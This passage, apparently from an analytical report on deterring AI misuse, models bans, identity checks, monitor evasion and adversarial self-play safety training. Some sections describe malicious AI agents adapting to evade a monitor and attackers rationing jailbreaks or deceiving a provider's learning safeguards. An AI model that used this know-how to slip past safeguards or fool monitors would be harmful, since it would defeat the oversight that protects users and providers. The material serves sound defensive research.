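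Competitors may also be reluctant to share what they know about risky customers. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) studies this problem among banks trying to detect money laundering. A bank that reports a risk may have to pay for an investigation while its rivals share the benefit. In the paper's simulations, welfare reached 54% of the best possible level without sharing, 56% with mandatory sharing, and 87% under a scheme that rewarded banks for reports that later proved accurate. The simulations used synthetic transactions, so they illustrate the incentives but don't measure how large the effect would be for real banks or AI companies.

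### How well to treat a new account

Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, turn the treatment of newcomers into a design choice. Each member of their community has a reputation from 0 to L. Following the rules raises it by one, and a reported breach resets it to 0. Newcomers start at K, which the designer chooses. A set of rules is "whitewash-proof" if

v(K) − v(θ) ≤ c for every reputation θ,

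where v(θ) is the long-run value of having reputation θ. In other words, nobody gains more by starting again than a new identity costs.

Suppose that an account in good standing is worth 180 to its owner, a new one 120, and a flagged one 60. Replacing a flagged account with a new one, known as whitewashing, gains the owner 60 minus the cost of a new identity. If a new identity costs 5, the provider can prevent whitewashing by reducing the value of new accounts to 65, but each honest newcomer then loses 55. If a new identity costs 60 or more, the provider can leave new accounts as they are.

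Zhang and colleagues find the same trade-off in numerical examples. Starting newcomers at the highest reputation produces the most welfare, but it prevents whitewashing only when members give up little by cooperating. When they give up more, the best starting reputation falls to 0. Their condition assumes that each member can whitewash only once, so a service whose users can do it repeatedly needs a different calculation.

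Under a fixed set of rules, longer punishments deter more misuse but lower welfare, because reports of breaches are sometimes wrong and some innocent users are punished. In the ban example with p = 0.5, deterring misuse that gains the user 10 requires a loss of at least 20. A two-period suspension is enough, since the user loses 18 + 16.2 = 34.2, compared with 180 under a permanent ban. An innocent user therefore loses about a fifth as much from the suspension. But the suspension deters misuse only if a new identity also costs at least 20, because otherwise the user can open another account.

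### Identity checks and trusted access

Providers can also base an account's access on how much they know about its owner. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities, but *Beyond Training* reports that its platform doesn't enforce the identity checks the company recommends.

An invented example shows why a provider might want two tiers. Future access is worth 180 in both, and p is 0.5.

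| | Basic tier | Trusted tier |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one act of misuse | 2 | 50 |
| Cost of a replacement identity | 5 | 150 |
| Highest gain deterred | 2.5 | 75 |

The threat of a ban is enough to deter misuse in each tier, at least for users who value legitimate access. If everyone could use the advanced abilities with a basic account, a ban would deter misuse only for gains up to 2.5, far below the 50 available. The provider could also check everyone, but if an honest user loses 3 in time and privacy from a check, and only 50 of every 1,000 newcomers need the advanced abilities, the newcomers would lose 3,000 in total, compared with 150 if the provider checked only those 50.

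The smaller total burden falls entirely on people with a legitimate need for the restricted help, such as security researchers. Independent researchers may find it harder to satisfy the provider than employees of large companies. Anyone who can't pass the checks loses the whole value of trusted access, so a modeller who counts only the time spent on them will underestimate the burden.

The relevant cost of a replacement identity is that of the cheapest way back in, which may be to buy, rent or steal someone else's account. If trusted accounts sell for 20, the trusted tier deters misuse only when the gain is 10 or less. A one-month wait for new accounts has a similar weakness. It delays every honest newcomer, but someone planning misuse can open ten accounts at once and wait only one month for all of them.

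Verified identities can also deter users who have no legitimate use for the service and so lose little from a ban alone. A provider that knows who they are can report them to the authorities, and opening a new account doesn't remove that risk.

### Why repetition allows many equilibria

The ban condition treats the provider's policy as fixed, but a provider has to keep paying for enforcement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it decides each month whether to spend 3 on a team that bans offenders. New users arrive each month and know what the provider did in earlier months. The provider loses 10 from misuse whether or not it has the team, because bans come after the harm. As in the review game, a user who attempts misuse gains 4 without enforcement and loses 12 with it.

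If there were only one month, the provider would skip enforcement to save the 3, users would attempt misuse, and the provider would lose 10. Repetition allows a better outcome if users refrain as long as the provider has always enforced its rules, but attempt misuse forever after a single failure to enforce. The provider then saves 3 by skipping a month but loses an extra 7 in every later month. With δ = 0.9, those later losses are worth 63 today, so the provider keeps enforcing and loses only 3 a month.

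But the bad outcome is still an equilibrium. If users expect no enforcement regardless of the provider's record, paying for the team achieves nothing, and the provider loses 10 every month. The two sides could also settle into a pattern where the provider enforces its rules every other month and users attempt misuse in the months between.

Results called folk theorems show how general this is. Manea's lecture notes, *Reputation*, give a version for one long-lived player facing a series of short-lived ones. If the long-lived player is patient enough, each payoff above a certain minimum, up to the best that the short-lived players' incentives allow, occurs in some equilibrium. In the example, any average monthly loss between 3 and 10 is possible. A modeller therefore can't predict the amount of misuse from the repeated game alone, and one who presents a single equilibrium also has to explain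 why users and the provider would expect it.

### How a provider's reputation narrows the possibilities

A little uncertainty among users about the provider can rule out most of the bad equilibria. Suppose users think there is a 1% chance that the provider always enforces its rules, whatever the expense. An ordinary provider can imitate such a provider by enforcing its own rules every month.

Users attempt misuse only if they think the chance of enforcement is at most 25%. So, by Bayes' rule, each month that they attempt it and the provider enforces its rules, their belief that the provider is the committed type at least quadruples, from 1% to 4%, then 16%, then 64%. After at most three such months, they expect enforcement and stop.

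The provider loses 13 in each of those three months and 3 in every other month. Even if the three larger losses come first, its discounted average loss is only about 5.7 a month with δ = 0.9 and 3.3 with δ = 0.99. The provider can guarantee this result by enforcing its rules, so no equilibrium can leave it worse off. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved the general theorem in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. If short-lived opponents give any positive probability to the committed type, the long-lived player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as that player becomes more patient. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* contrasts such sharp predictions with the many outcomes that folk theorems allow.

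The 1989 theorem is of limited use here because it covers commitments to a fixed action, whereas the provider in the review game gained from commitment only by reviewing accounts at random. Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to random policies in 1992, but users need a much longer record to learn a review rate than to notice that a provider always does the same thing.

Users also have to see enough of what the provider does. Levine and Fudenberg note that when players don't move simultaneously, opponents may be unable to tell some strategies apart. As with reviews, when deterrence succeeds, users see no bans. This doesn't harm the provider while users keep refraining from misuse, but benign users who left because of mistaken bans may never see that the provider has become more accurate. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games that can end early in this way and finds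 conditions under which the long-lived player still gets the Stackelberg payoff.

The theorem also assumes that opponents care only about the present. This assumption fits a person with one harmful request better than a criminal group that expects to be active for years. Such a group might accept losses for several months to find out whether the provider will give up.

### Using private knowledge gives it away

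A provider may want users to know about its enforcement, but each side knows things it would prefer to hide. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated zero-sum games in which only one of the two players knows which of several games they are playing. Using that knowledge tends to reveal it, so the informed player must decide how much to use.

Suppose a user knows which of two weaknesses in a safeguard works. The provider thinks each is equally likely to be the one that works, can guard one per day, and sees which one the user tries but not whether it succeeds. A user who always tries the working weakness has a 50% chance of success on the first day. The provider then knows which to guard, and the user never succeeds again. If the user instead picks a weakness at random every day, the provider learns nothing, and the user succeeds on average one day in four. Both plans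 have 0.5 expected successes after two days, and random choice has more from the third day on.

Someone with a working jailbreak may ration it for the same reason. Suppose that using it once a day carries a 1% chance per day that it is detected and fixed, and using it ten times a day carries a 20% chance. On average, the jailbreak then lasts 100 days at the slower rate, for 100 uses, but only five days at the faster rate, for 50 uses. A patient user would choose the slower rate. Infrequent use is therefore only weak evidence that few people have a jailbreak.

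The provider's own testing can reverse this choice. If the provider has a 5% chance each day of finding the weakness independently of the user's activity, the slower rate yields about 17 uses on average and the faster one about 42, so users would choose the faster rate. A rise in misuse after a provider starts searching harder may come from people using existing jailbreaks faster because they expect to lose them.

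A provider that detects misuse must decide whether to act immediately or wait. Authorities face a similar decision in Ni and colleagues' model of money laundering, and they have two reasons to wait. Launderers watch which transactions the authorities freeze, infer the detection policy, and respond by splitting payments or replacing accounts. Freezing an account also stops the authorities from learning who else deals with it.

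Suppose an AI provider finds one of ten linked accounts, each doing 1 unit of harm a day. If it watches that account for ten days, it can identify and ban all ten, but they will have done 100 units of harm by then. If it bans the one account immediately, the other nine continue until the provider finds them another way. They do 270 units of harm if that takes 30 days, so waiting is better, but only 72 if it takes eight days, in which case the provider should ban the first account immediately.

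Waiting also weakens deterrence. In the first example, delaying the ban by three periods reduces the value of the lost access from 180 to about 131. The largest gain from misuse that the ban can deter therefore falls from 90 to about 66, before counting further misuse during the delay. If one more act could cause severe harm, the provider may not be able to wait. It could block the dangerous requests immediately and keep the account open to learn more, although the refusals might alert the user.

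### A simulation of repeated bans

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, tested how the remaining offenders can learn from bans. They simulated a social media platform with 100 benign AI agents and ten malicious ones that tried to defraud them. Another AI model monitored public posts and comments, gave each agent a risk score, and banned those above a threshold. In the main test, with malicious agents running on DeepSeek-V3, banning reduced the share of benign agents that lost money from 15% to 3%.

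In a further test, the researchers let the malicious agents adapt over five rounds of bans, each removing 20% of them. After a ban, the survivors received a record of the banned agent's public behaviour and adjusted their own. The monitor banned no benign agents, but its average recall, the share of malicious agents it detected, fell from roughly 90% to about 75%.

Recall fell, as the theory predicts, but the experiment was small. It started with ten malicious agents, so each one accounts for at least ten percentage points of recall in a single run, and the whole fall amounts to one or two agents. The absence of mistaken bans is also limited evidence. If 3% of benign users were at risk of a mistaken ban, a test with 100 of them would still produce none about one time in twenty. The benign agents also all ran on the same model and probably varied less than real users do.

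The setting also differs from misuse of an AI assistant because the monitor looked for fraud in public posts, not for harmful requests in private conversations. The study doesn't describe any updates to the monitor between rounds, and its account of the test doesn't mention banned agents returning under new identities. Such returns would have kept the number of offenders from falling.

The ban condition gives a rough idea of how much the lost recall would matter. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.75 and users can't replace their identities, the largest gain from misuse that a ban can deter falls from 162 to 135. If a new identity costs 5, that limit falls from 4.5 to 3.75. In this example, cheap identities weaken deterrence far more than five rounds of adaptation do.

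## Testing whether adaptation settles down

The malicious agents in Ren and colleagues' simulation adapted over five rounds of bans, too few to tell whether detection would have levelled off, recovered or kept falling. Most of the models so far solve for an equilibrium and assume both sides reach it. Real providers and users have to find it by reacting to what they see, and some ways of reacting never lead to it.

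### Two channels and one monitor

Suppose users who seek misuse can reach a model through two channels, such as a chat app (A) and a programming interface (B), and the provider can watch only one at a time. An unwatched attempt is worth 3 to the users on A and 1 on B, and a watched attempt is worth nothing. The provider loses whatever the users gain, so the game is zero-sum.

If the provider watches A with probability w, an attempt is worth 3(1 − w) on A and w on B. These values are equal when w = 0.75. If users choose A with probability a, the provider loses 1 − a on average by watching A and 3a by watching B. These losses are equal when a = 0.25. In equilibrium, the provider watches A three quarters of the time, users choose it one quarter of the time, and an attempt is worth 0.75 on average. Users mostly avoid the more valuable channel because the provider guards it more heavily.

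Suppose each side makes its best response to the other's latest choice. The provider watches A, so users move to B. The provider follows them to B, users return to A, and the provider follows again. These four steps repeat forever. The spam filter in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment fell into this kind of cycle.

A longer memory changes the outcome. In fictitious play, each side assumes the other chooses at random with fixed probabilities, estimates those probabilities from all of the other's past choices, and plays its best response. In the table below, both sides start with A, and a side that is indifferent repeats its last choice.

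| Rounds | Provider watches | Users choose | Value of an attempt | Provider's share on A so far | Users' share on A so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2–5 | A | B | 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 6–7 | B | B | 0 | 71% | 14% |
| 8–9 | B | A | 3 | 56% | 33% |
| 10–17 | A | A | 0 | 76% | 65% |
| 18–45 | A | B | 1 | 91% | 24% |

After 100 rounds the two shares are 82% and 29%, and after 1,000 they are 75.8% and 28.5%. The average value of an attempt over those 1,000 rounds is 0.74. The averages are approaching the equilibrium, but the choices in individual rounds are not. The streaks get longer because each new round counts for less against a growing record. When users move to B in round 2, the provider follows in round 6, but when they move to B in round 970, it doesn't follow until round 1,142.

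### Cycles that don't die out

Learning can fail to settle even when it is more gradual than fictitious play, which switches abruptly. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of gradual rules. Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far, then picks the mix of actions with the highest total after subtracting a penalty that discourages lopsided mixes. The paper proves that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both sides use all their actions, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

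With one common penalty, a modeller can calculate the path in the two-channel game. The quantity

−[0.75 ln w + 0.25 ln(1 − w)] − [0.25 ln a + 0.75 ln(1 − a)]

never changes during play. It is smallest at the equilibrium, so play that starts away from the equilibrium stays away from it. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) treats such a quantity as the energy of a physical system, which corresponds here to the total distance from equilibrium. If both sides start at 50%, the share of users on channel A swings between about 4% and 61% indefinitely, while its average over each full cycle is exactly 25%.

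Someone reading weekly misuse counts could easily misinterpret such a swing. If a provider retrained its classifier for channel A just before misuse there fell from 61% to 4%, it would probably credit the new classifier, even though misuse would have fallen anyway. Nor would a later rise to 61% be evidence of a new jailbreak. A trend over part of a cycle is of little use, but the average over a whole cycle is a reasonable estimate of the equilibrium.

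In some games, play settles at least partly. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also proved that play gradually drops every action that no equilibrium uses. If there were a third channel where an unwatched attempt was worth 0.5, users would abandon it, since they can get 0.75 elsewhere, but they would keep cycling between A and B. Play settles completely only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither side randomizes in it. For example, if watching channel A only cut the value of an attempt there from 3 to 1.5, users would choose A whether or not the provider watched it. The provider would then always watch A, and neither side would change its choice.

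The review game has the same cycles even though it isn't zero-sum, because rescaling one side's payoffs and making the kind of adjustment used earlier for search and running costs turns it into a zero-sum game. But the theorem assumes that both sides adjust continuously and that the payoffs stay fixed. Providers update their safeguards in steps, and a new model can change what misuse is worth, so real records are unlikely to follow the calculated path. The result is still a good reason not to assume that learning leads to equilibrium.

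### When retraining settles

Providers often adapt by retraining a classifier on recent data, which includes users' reactions to the previous classifier. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analysed this loop. It defines a performatively stable classifier as one that is the best for the data its own use produces, so retraining would return the same classifier.

Suppose a provider splits its monitoring between the two channels and puts a share θ on channel A. At each retraining, it sets θ to the share of misuse that came through A in the last period. Users move away from A as θ rises. In all three cases below, the stable point is 0.6 and θ starts at 0.7. The cases differ only in sensitivity, which is how far the share of misuse on A moves per unit change in θ.

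| Sensitivity | θ after successive retrainings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.63, 0.59, 0.61 | Settles at 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.70, 0.50, 0.70 | Alternates forever |
| 1.2 | 0.70, 0.48, 0.74, 0.43, 0.81 | Swings grow |

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the data can shift per unit of change in the classifier's parameters. γ is the strong convexity of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. β is its smoothness, a limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example, the loss is the squared gap between θ and the share of misuse on A, so γ and β are both 2 and ε has to be below 1.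 When the provider has only a sample of the data, the guarantee requires ε to be below γ/(2β), and retraining ends up only near the stable point.

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the whole population switches behaviour when θ crosses 0.5, and retraining moves θ back and forth between 0 and 1. Identical users would switch together like this, but users with different gains, as in the purification example, would react more smoothly.

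Benign users also help retraining settle, since most of them probably don't react to the classifier. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share α of the data never reacts, the limit on the sensitivity ε rises to γ/((1 − α)β). With ε = 1.2, retraining would settle if more than a sixth of the data never reacted.

The theorem is hard to apply directly to the classifiers that AI companies use. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence is not guaranteed when an assumption fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gets closer by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. A more basic difficulty is that the theorem requires users to react to a given classifier in the same way whenever the provider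 uses it, but a user who has learned a trick doesn't forget it when the provider goes back to an older classifier.

Retraining can also converge to a safeguard that protects poorly. Suppose that a safeguard of strength θ, between 0 and 1, causes a loss of ½θ² from over-refusal and prevents harm of bθ. A stronger safeguard persuades more users to give up, so b equals 0.8θ. At each retraining, the provider treats the current b as fixed and chooses the best strength for it, θ = b. Starting from 0.5, it measures b = 0.4 and lowers the strength to 0.4, then to 0.32, and eventually almost to zero. But its net loss, over-refusal minus prevented harm, is ½θ² − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at zero strength and lowest at full strength.

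*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that this can happen when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, a range in which retraining reliably converges. The provider in the example loses deterrence because it treats users' current behaviour as fixed, much like the provider without commitment in the review game. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the best classifier is the one the provider would choose in a Stackelberg equilibrium. They prove that the stable classifier is close to the best one when users react weakly, so the gap matters most for safeguards whose main purpose is to change behaviour.

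### Users who make mistakes

In the model so far, users always pick the action with the highest payoff. Under quantal response, a standard model of imperfect choice, they are more likely to pick actions with higher payoffs but don't always pick the best one. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) says that such players "better respond". In the usual form, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λ × payoff). If λ is 0, every action is equally likely, and as λ grows, users' behaviour approaches a best response.

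Users' small mistakes can greatly increase the provider's loss when a safeguard relies on users being almost indifferent between attempting misuse and refraining. In the review game with one misuse-seeking account among every ten flagged, a review rate of 26% gave an attempt an expected payoff of −0.16, so all users refrained. With λ = 1, about 46% of misuse-seeking users would attempt misuse anyway, and the provider's loss would rise from 0.26 to 1.96 per flagged account. The provider's best review rate would then be about 49%, at which only 2% of these users make an attempt and the loss is 0.54. In the two-channel game, users' mistakes don't affect a provider that watches A 75% of the time, because it loses 0.75 per attempt whichever channel they choose.

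*Beyond Best Response* (2026) reports a similar pattern in games where a defender commits first and an attacker then picks a target. Errors in the defender's model of the attacker matter mainly when they affect the choice among tied targets, and ties are normal in Stackelberg solutions. But allowing for mistakes brought only modest improvements, and the attacker moves once and does not learn.

Experiments with people support modelling attackers' mistakes. The 2016 survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* describes two approaches, one that predicts how human attackers choose and one that only limits the damage if they don't choose optimally. The second had done better in earlier comparisons, but *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* tested the question again with 547 people who played 11,102 games, and found that modelling attackers'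 behaviour has value. According to the survey, the improved model replaces expected payoff with a subjective utility, which can weigh the information the attacker sees differently from a strict calculation.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* describes experiments in which human attackers got limited observations of a defender's random strategy. Defenders did better when they allowed for anchoring bias in the attackers' estimates of the strategy's probabilities. Users who infer a review rate from a few accounts could have this bias as well as the sampling errors described earlier.

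In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues criticise earlier models for learning from attackers' past choices without considering how success or failure would change their next ones. More data from the first rounds doesn't solve this, because attackers may have faced only a small share of the situations that the defender needs to predict. Similarly, a provider that has always used a high review rate has little evidence about what users would do at a low one. None of these experiments involved AI safeguards, and a value of λ estimated from people choosing among a few targets may not fit someone who spends weeks looking for a jailbreak.

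### Mistakes that last

Even with long experience, users may not correct their errors if they never consider the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study players who learn from data but consider only a limited set of explanations, all of which may be wrong. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player best responds to whichever of these explanations fits the data best, and the data depend on what the players do.

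Suppose a provider reviews 50% of accounts that make serious requests and 10% of those that make mild ones. As in the review game, misuse gains the user 4 if it escapes review and loses 12 if it doesn't. Users who knew both rates would make only mild requests, because a serious request has an expected payoff of −4. Now suppose that users assume a single review rate for all requests, and that a quarter of their requests are serious. They get caught in 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20% of attempts. At a single rate of 20%, an attempt would have an expected payoff of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.8, so they keep making both kinds. More experience doesn't correct their mistake, because they still get caught 20% of the time.

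The extra reviews of serious requests catch people but don't deter them. The provider could change that by announcing that it reviews such requests more often, which would give users the explanation they lack.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the players' behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But it may not converge, and a steady pattern in the data doesn't show that either side understands the other. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) applies both fictitious play and Berk-Nash equilibria to the defence of computer networks, and tests defence strategies on emulated copies of the systems they protect.

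### Why old test results overstate protection

Inferring that a safeguard is reliable because it has passed many tests assumes that attackers stay the same. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) studies a player who practises a strategy against an opponent that learns, and must decide when to rely on it. Suppose the strategy wins 95% of its games against one opponent forever, but against another it wins 95% of the first 200 games and 50% after that. After 200 games, the two records look alike. Another game would give some evidence of the drop, but it would also give the opponent another chance to adapt.

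They prove that no rule for when to stop testing can be both reliable and useful if it depends only on the results. An opponent who sees the same results can work out when the player will stop and change its behaviour at that point. The player therefore has to choose the stopping time partly at random and keep the random part secret, like the secret coin toss that decided when to review accounts.

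Even then, reliability requires many more tests. Reducing the tolerated chance of a wrong decision from 5% to 1% takes only about one and a half times as many games against an unchanging opponent, but about five times as many against one that adapts. The strategy's advantage also has to last through all of those games, and if it can fade sooner, no amount of testing is enough.

More testing can even make the result worse. Lyu and Xu replayed rock-paper-scissors matches between 21 people and a bot that learns a player's habits, using their own method to choose the player's moves. The method had to find a strategy that would still win at least 55% of the time in the next round, or decline to choose. With 80 rounds available, it succeeded in 8.8% of replays. With 200 rounds, it succeeded in 1.6%, because its longer first test gave the bot more time to learn.

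Real attackers learn nothing from a provider's private tests, so these results apply mainly to tests on a live system and to outside testers who share what they learn. The results also apply to users who seek misuse, since each time they try a jailbreak, the provider has a chance to notice it.

Private test results still become outdated, because attackers keep searching after the test ends. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts on the day of the test, and each week there is a 5% chance that someone finds and shares a method that lowers the block rate to 20%. If the provider doesn't respond, after 12 weeks there is a 54% chance that nobody has shared such a method, and the safeguard blocks about 63% of attempts on average. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to them. Their success rates were above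 90% for most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found rates near zero.

Attackers can also shape the evidence on purpose. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a player whose opponent learns only from how often the player has chosen each action. They measure how much more the player gains by misleading this opponent than by announcing the best possible mix of actions and keeping to it. Depending on the game, this "deception bonus" can be zero, arbitrarily large, or proportional to the number of rounds.

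Suppose that the provider in the two-channel game uses fictitious play and that users know this. They can predict which channel it will watch and always use the other. After the first round, users repeat a cycle of one attempt on A followed by three on B. The four attempts are worth 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, or 1.5 each, which is twice the equilibrium value. Users choose A 25% of the time and the provider watches it 75% of the time, as in equilibrium, yet the provider never catches anyone. To notice this, it would have to compare the two sides' choices round by round instead of looking at averages. It could limit users to 0.75 per attempt by choosing at random each round, with a 75% chance of watching A.

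The same reasoning applies to a user with two jailbreaks, who could use the weaker one while the provider collects data and retrains, and save the stronger one for later. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best deceptive plan against this kind of learner is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games, so planning the best deception is hard in large games. But the pattern in the two-channel game takes no elaborate planning, and a predictable provider shouldn't count on attackers missing it.

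### What to check before calling a pattern settled

A modeller who sees a steady level of misuse, or wants to predict one, can make four checks:

- Compare how fast each side adapts. In the simple two-channel cycle, suppose that users take x days to leave a watched channel and the provider takes y days to follow them. With a constant number of attempts per day, an attempt is worth 2y/(x + y) on average. If both take equally long, this is 1, and the provider would do better to randomize and lose 0.75. If the provider takes seven days and users take one, it is 1.75. If those times are reversed, it is 0.25, and the provider has no reason to want the cycle to end. The provider's time includes noticing the move as well as its repair speed.

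- Find out how much history each side uses. A provider that looks only at last week's data will chase users from channel to channel. One that gives every past week equal weight will react more and more slowly, as in round 970. Users' memory may be longer than the provider's records, because published jailbreaks stay available.

- Mark the dates on which new capabilities arrived. If a new model raises the value of an unwatched attempt on A from 3 to 5, the equilibrium share of users on A falls from 25% to 17%, because the provider watches A 83% of the time instead of 75%. A drop in attempts on A could therefore mean that misuse there has become more valuable. If models change faster than play completes a cycle, averages from the record will mix several different games.

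- Separate new users from established ones. Newcomers haven't yet learned which channel the provider watches, so a steady flow of them makes the population less sensitive and retraining more likely to settle. A widely shared jailbreak can instead bring in many people at once, with different gains and skills, and averages from before they arrived no longer apply. Account age is an imperfect way to tell the groups apart, since a banned user who returns under a new identity looks like a newcomer but remembers everything.

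## Training safeguards against a simulated attacker

Before release, a provider can also train one language model to attack and another to defend, letting each adapt to the other. The provider hopes the defender will end up near an equilibrium strategy. Both models learn through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores usually come from a third model, the judge.

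### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a method called Self-RedTeam, which they first released in June 2025. A single model plays both attacker and defender. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or benign request and rewrites it. It should make a harmful request harder to recognize and a benign one look suspicious, without changing what either asks for.
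2. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. Each role reasons privately first.
3. The judge decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. The training program turns these labels into rewards and updates the model.

The defender gains r_harm for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains r_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. With invented values of 2 for r_harm and 1 for r_refusal, its rewards are:

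| | Harmless answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Benign prompt | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The attacker receives the negative of these numbers, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Without benign prompts, the defender could win by refusing everything. Other, smaller rewards keep the private reasoning in the right format and discourage the attacker from changing a request's meaning.

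In each update, the program plays a batch of rounds with the current model, compares each output's reward with the average for the same role, and adjusts the shared parameters. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from its original version. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 requests, half of them harmful, and sent half of each kind to the defender unchanged. They stopped after 200 updates, which took two to four hours on four graphics processors. The full method also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model generally useful.

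### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. In the theorem's simplified payoffs, an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and any other safe answer scores 0 or more.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's score at −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium score is −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so its strategy isn't a best response and the pair isn't an equilibrium.

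This argument holds only if every prompt has a safe answer that scores at least 0. In the training reward, refusing a benign prompt scores r_harm − r_refusal, so the condition fails if r_refusal exceeds r_harm. The weights therefore affect whether the guarantee holds, as well as the balance between safety and over-refusal.

The judge must also be right, because a harmful answer that it mistakes for a safe one counts as safe under the theorem. The simulated attacker gets no reward for finding such mistakes, so training does not encourage it to look for them, but a real user who found one would still get harmful help.

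The proof also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, but the trained attacker has to preserve the meaning of the requests it receives, and the penalty for drifting keeps its writing close to the original model's. Liu and colleagues so restate the guarantee for a game in which the attacker must obey such constraints, which means it covers only attackers who obey them.

Finally, both sides have to reach the equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will, and the cycles described in the previous section are one reason they might not.

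### What the training changed

Liu and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models and one Llama model whose refusal training had been removed. The table shows results on WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes benign prompts that look harmful and harmful prompts disguised as innocent ones. The training requests came from undisguised parts of the same collection.

| Model | Harmful answers, before → after | Benign prompts answered, before → after |
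|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

These are large improvements, but a model that still gives harmful answers to a fifth or more of disguised requests is far from the theorem's equilibrium. On HarmBench, another collection, harmful answers to prepared jailbreaks fell by a third to a half for the four instruction-tuned models. Attacks spread over several turns were harder to stop, and their success rate against the 14B model fell only from 76% to 66%.

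The paper's headline reduction of "up to 95%" seems to refer to plain harmful requests, where Llama's rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Users who seek misuse would probably try disguised requests after a refusal, so the table better shows what they would face.

### Safe on average or safe every time

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object that this theorem guarantees safety only on average. An invented example with two prompts shows the problem. The best possible answer to prompt A scores 0, and the defender always gives it. The best possible answer to prompt B scores 1, but the defender gives it only 60% of the time and otherwise gives an unsafe answer that scores −1, so it averages 0.2 on B. The attacker always sends A because the defender scores lower on it, so the defender gains nothing by improving its answers to B. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet 40% of answers to B would be unsafe.

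Liu and colleagues avoid this case in their proof by assuming that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models usually choose among possible answers at random, so the objection matters in practice.

Wen and colleagues instead use a subgame-perfect equilibrium, as Han and Zhu did for conversations, so the defender has to give a best answer even to prompts the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe answer, the best answers are safe. Giving a worse answer even occasionally would lower the defender's average payoff, so every answer it might give is safe.

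This guarantee is stronger mainly because the definition is stricter. A defender that answers every possible prompt as well as possible is safe against any attacker, however the attacker was trained. In practice, no training run covers every prompt, and the simulated attacker chooses which ones the defender trains on.

In MAGIC, released in February 2026, Wen and colleagues used separate models for the attacker and the defender. They first taught the attacker 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks. They then alternated between training the defender against a frozen attacker and training the attacker against a frozen defender.

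Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved early on but later struggled to make progress. They describe the game as reaching an equilibrium, but the test shows only that this attacker had stopped finding better attacks with this training method. Five other automated attacks still succeeded against the 7B defender on 11% to 55% of HarmBench requests.

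### Separate models with different goals

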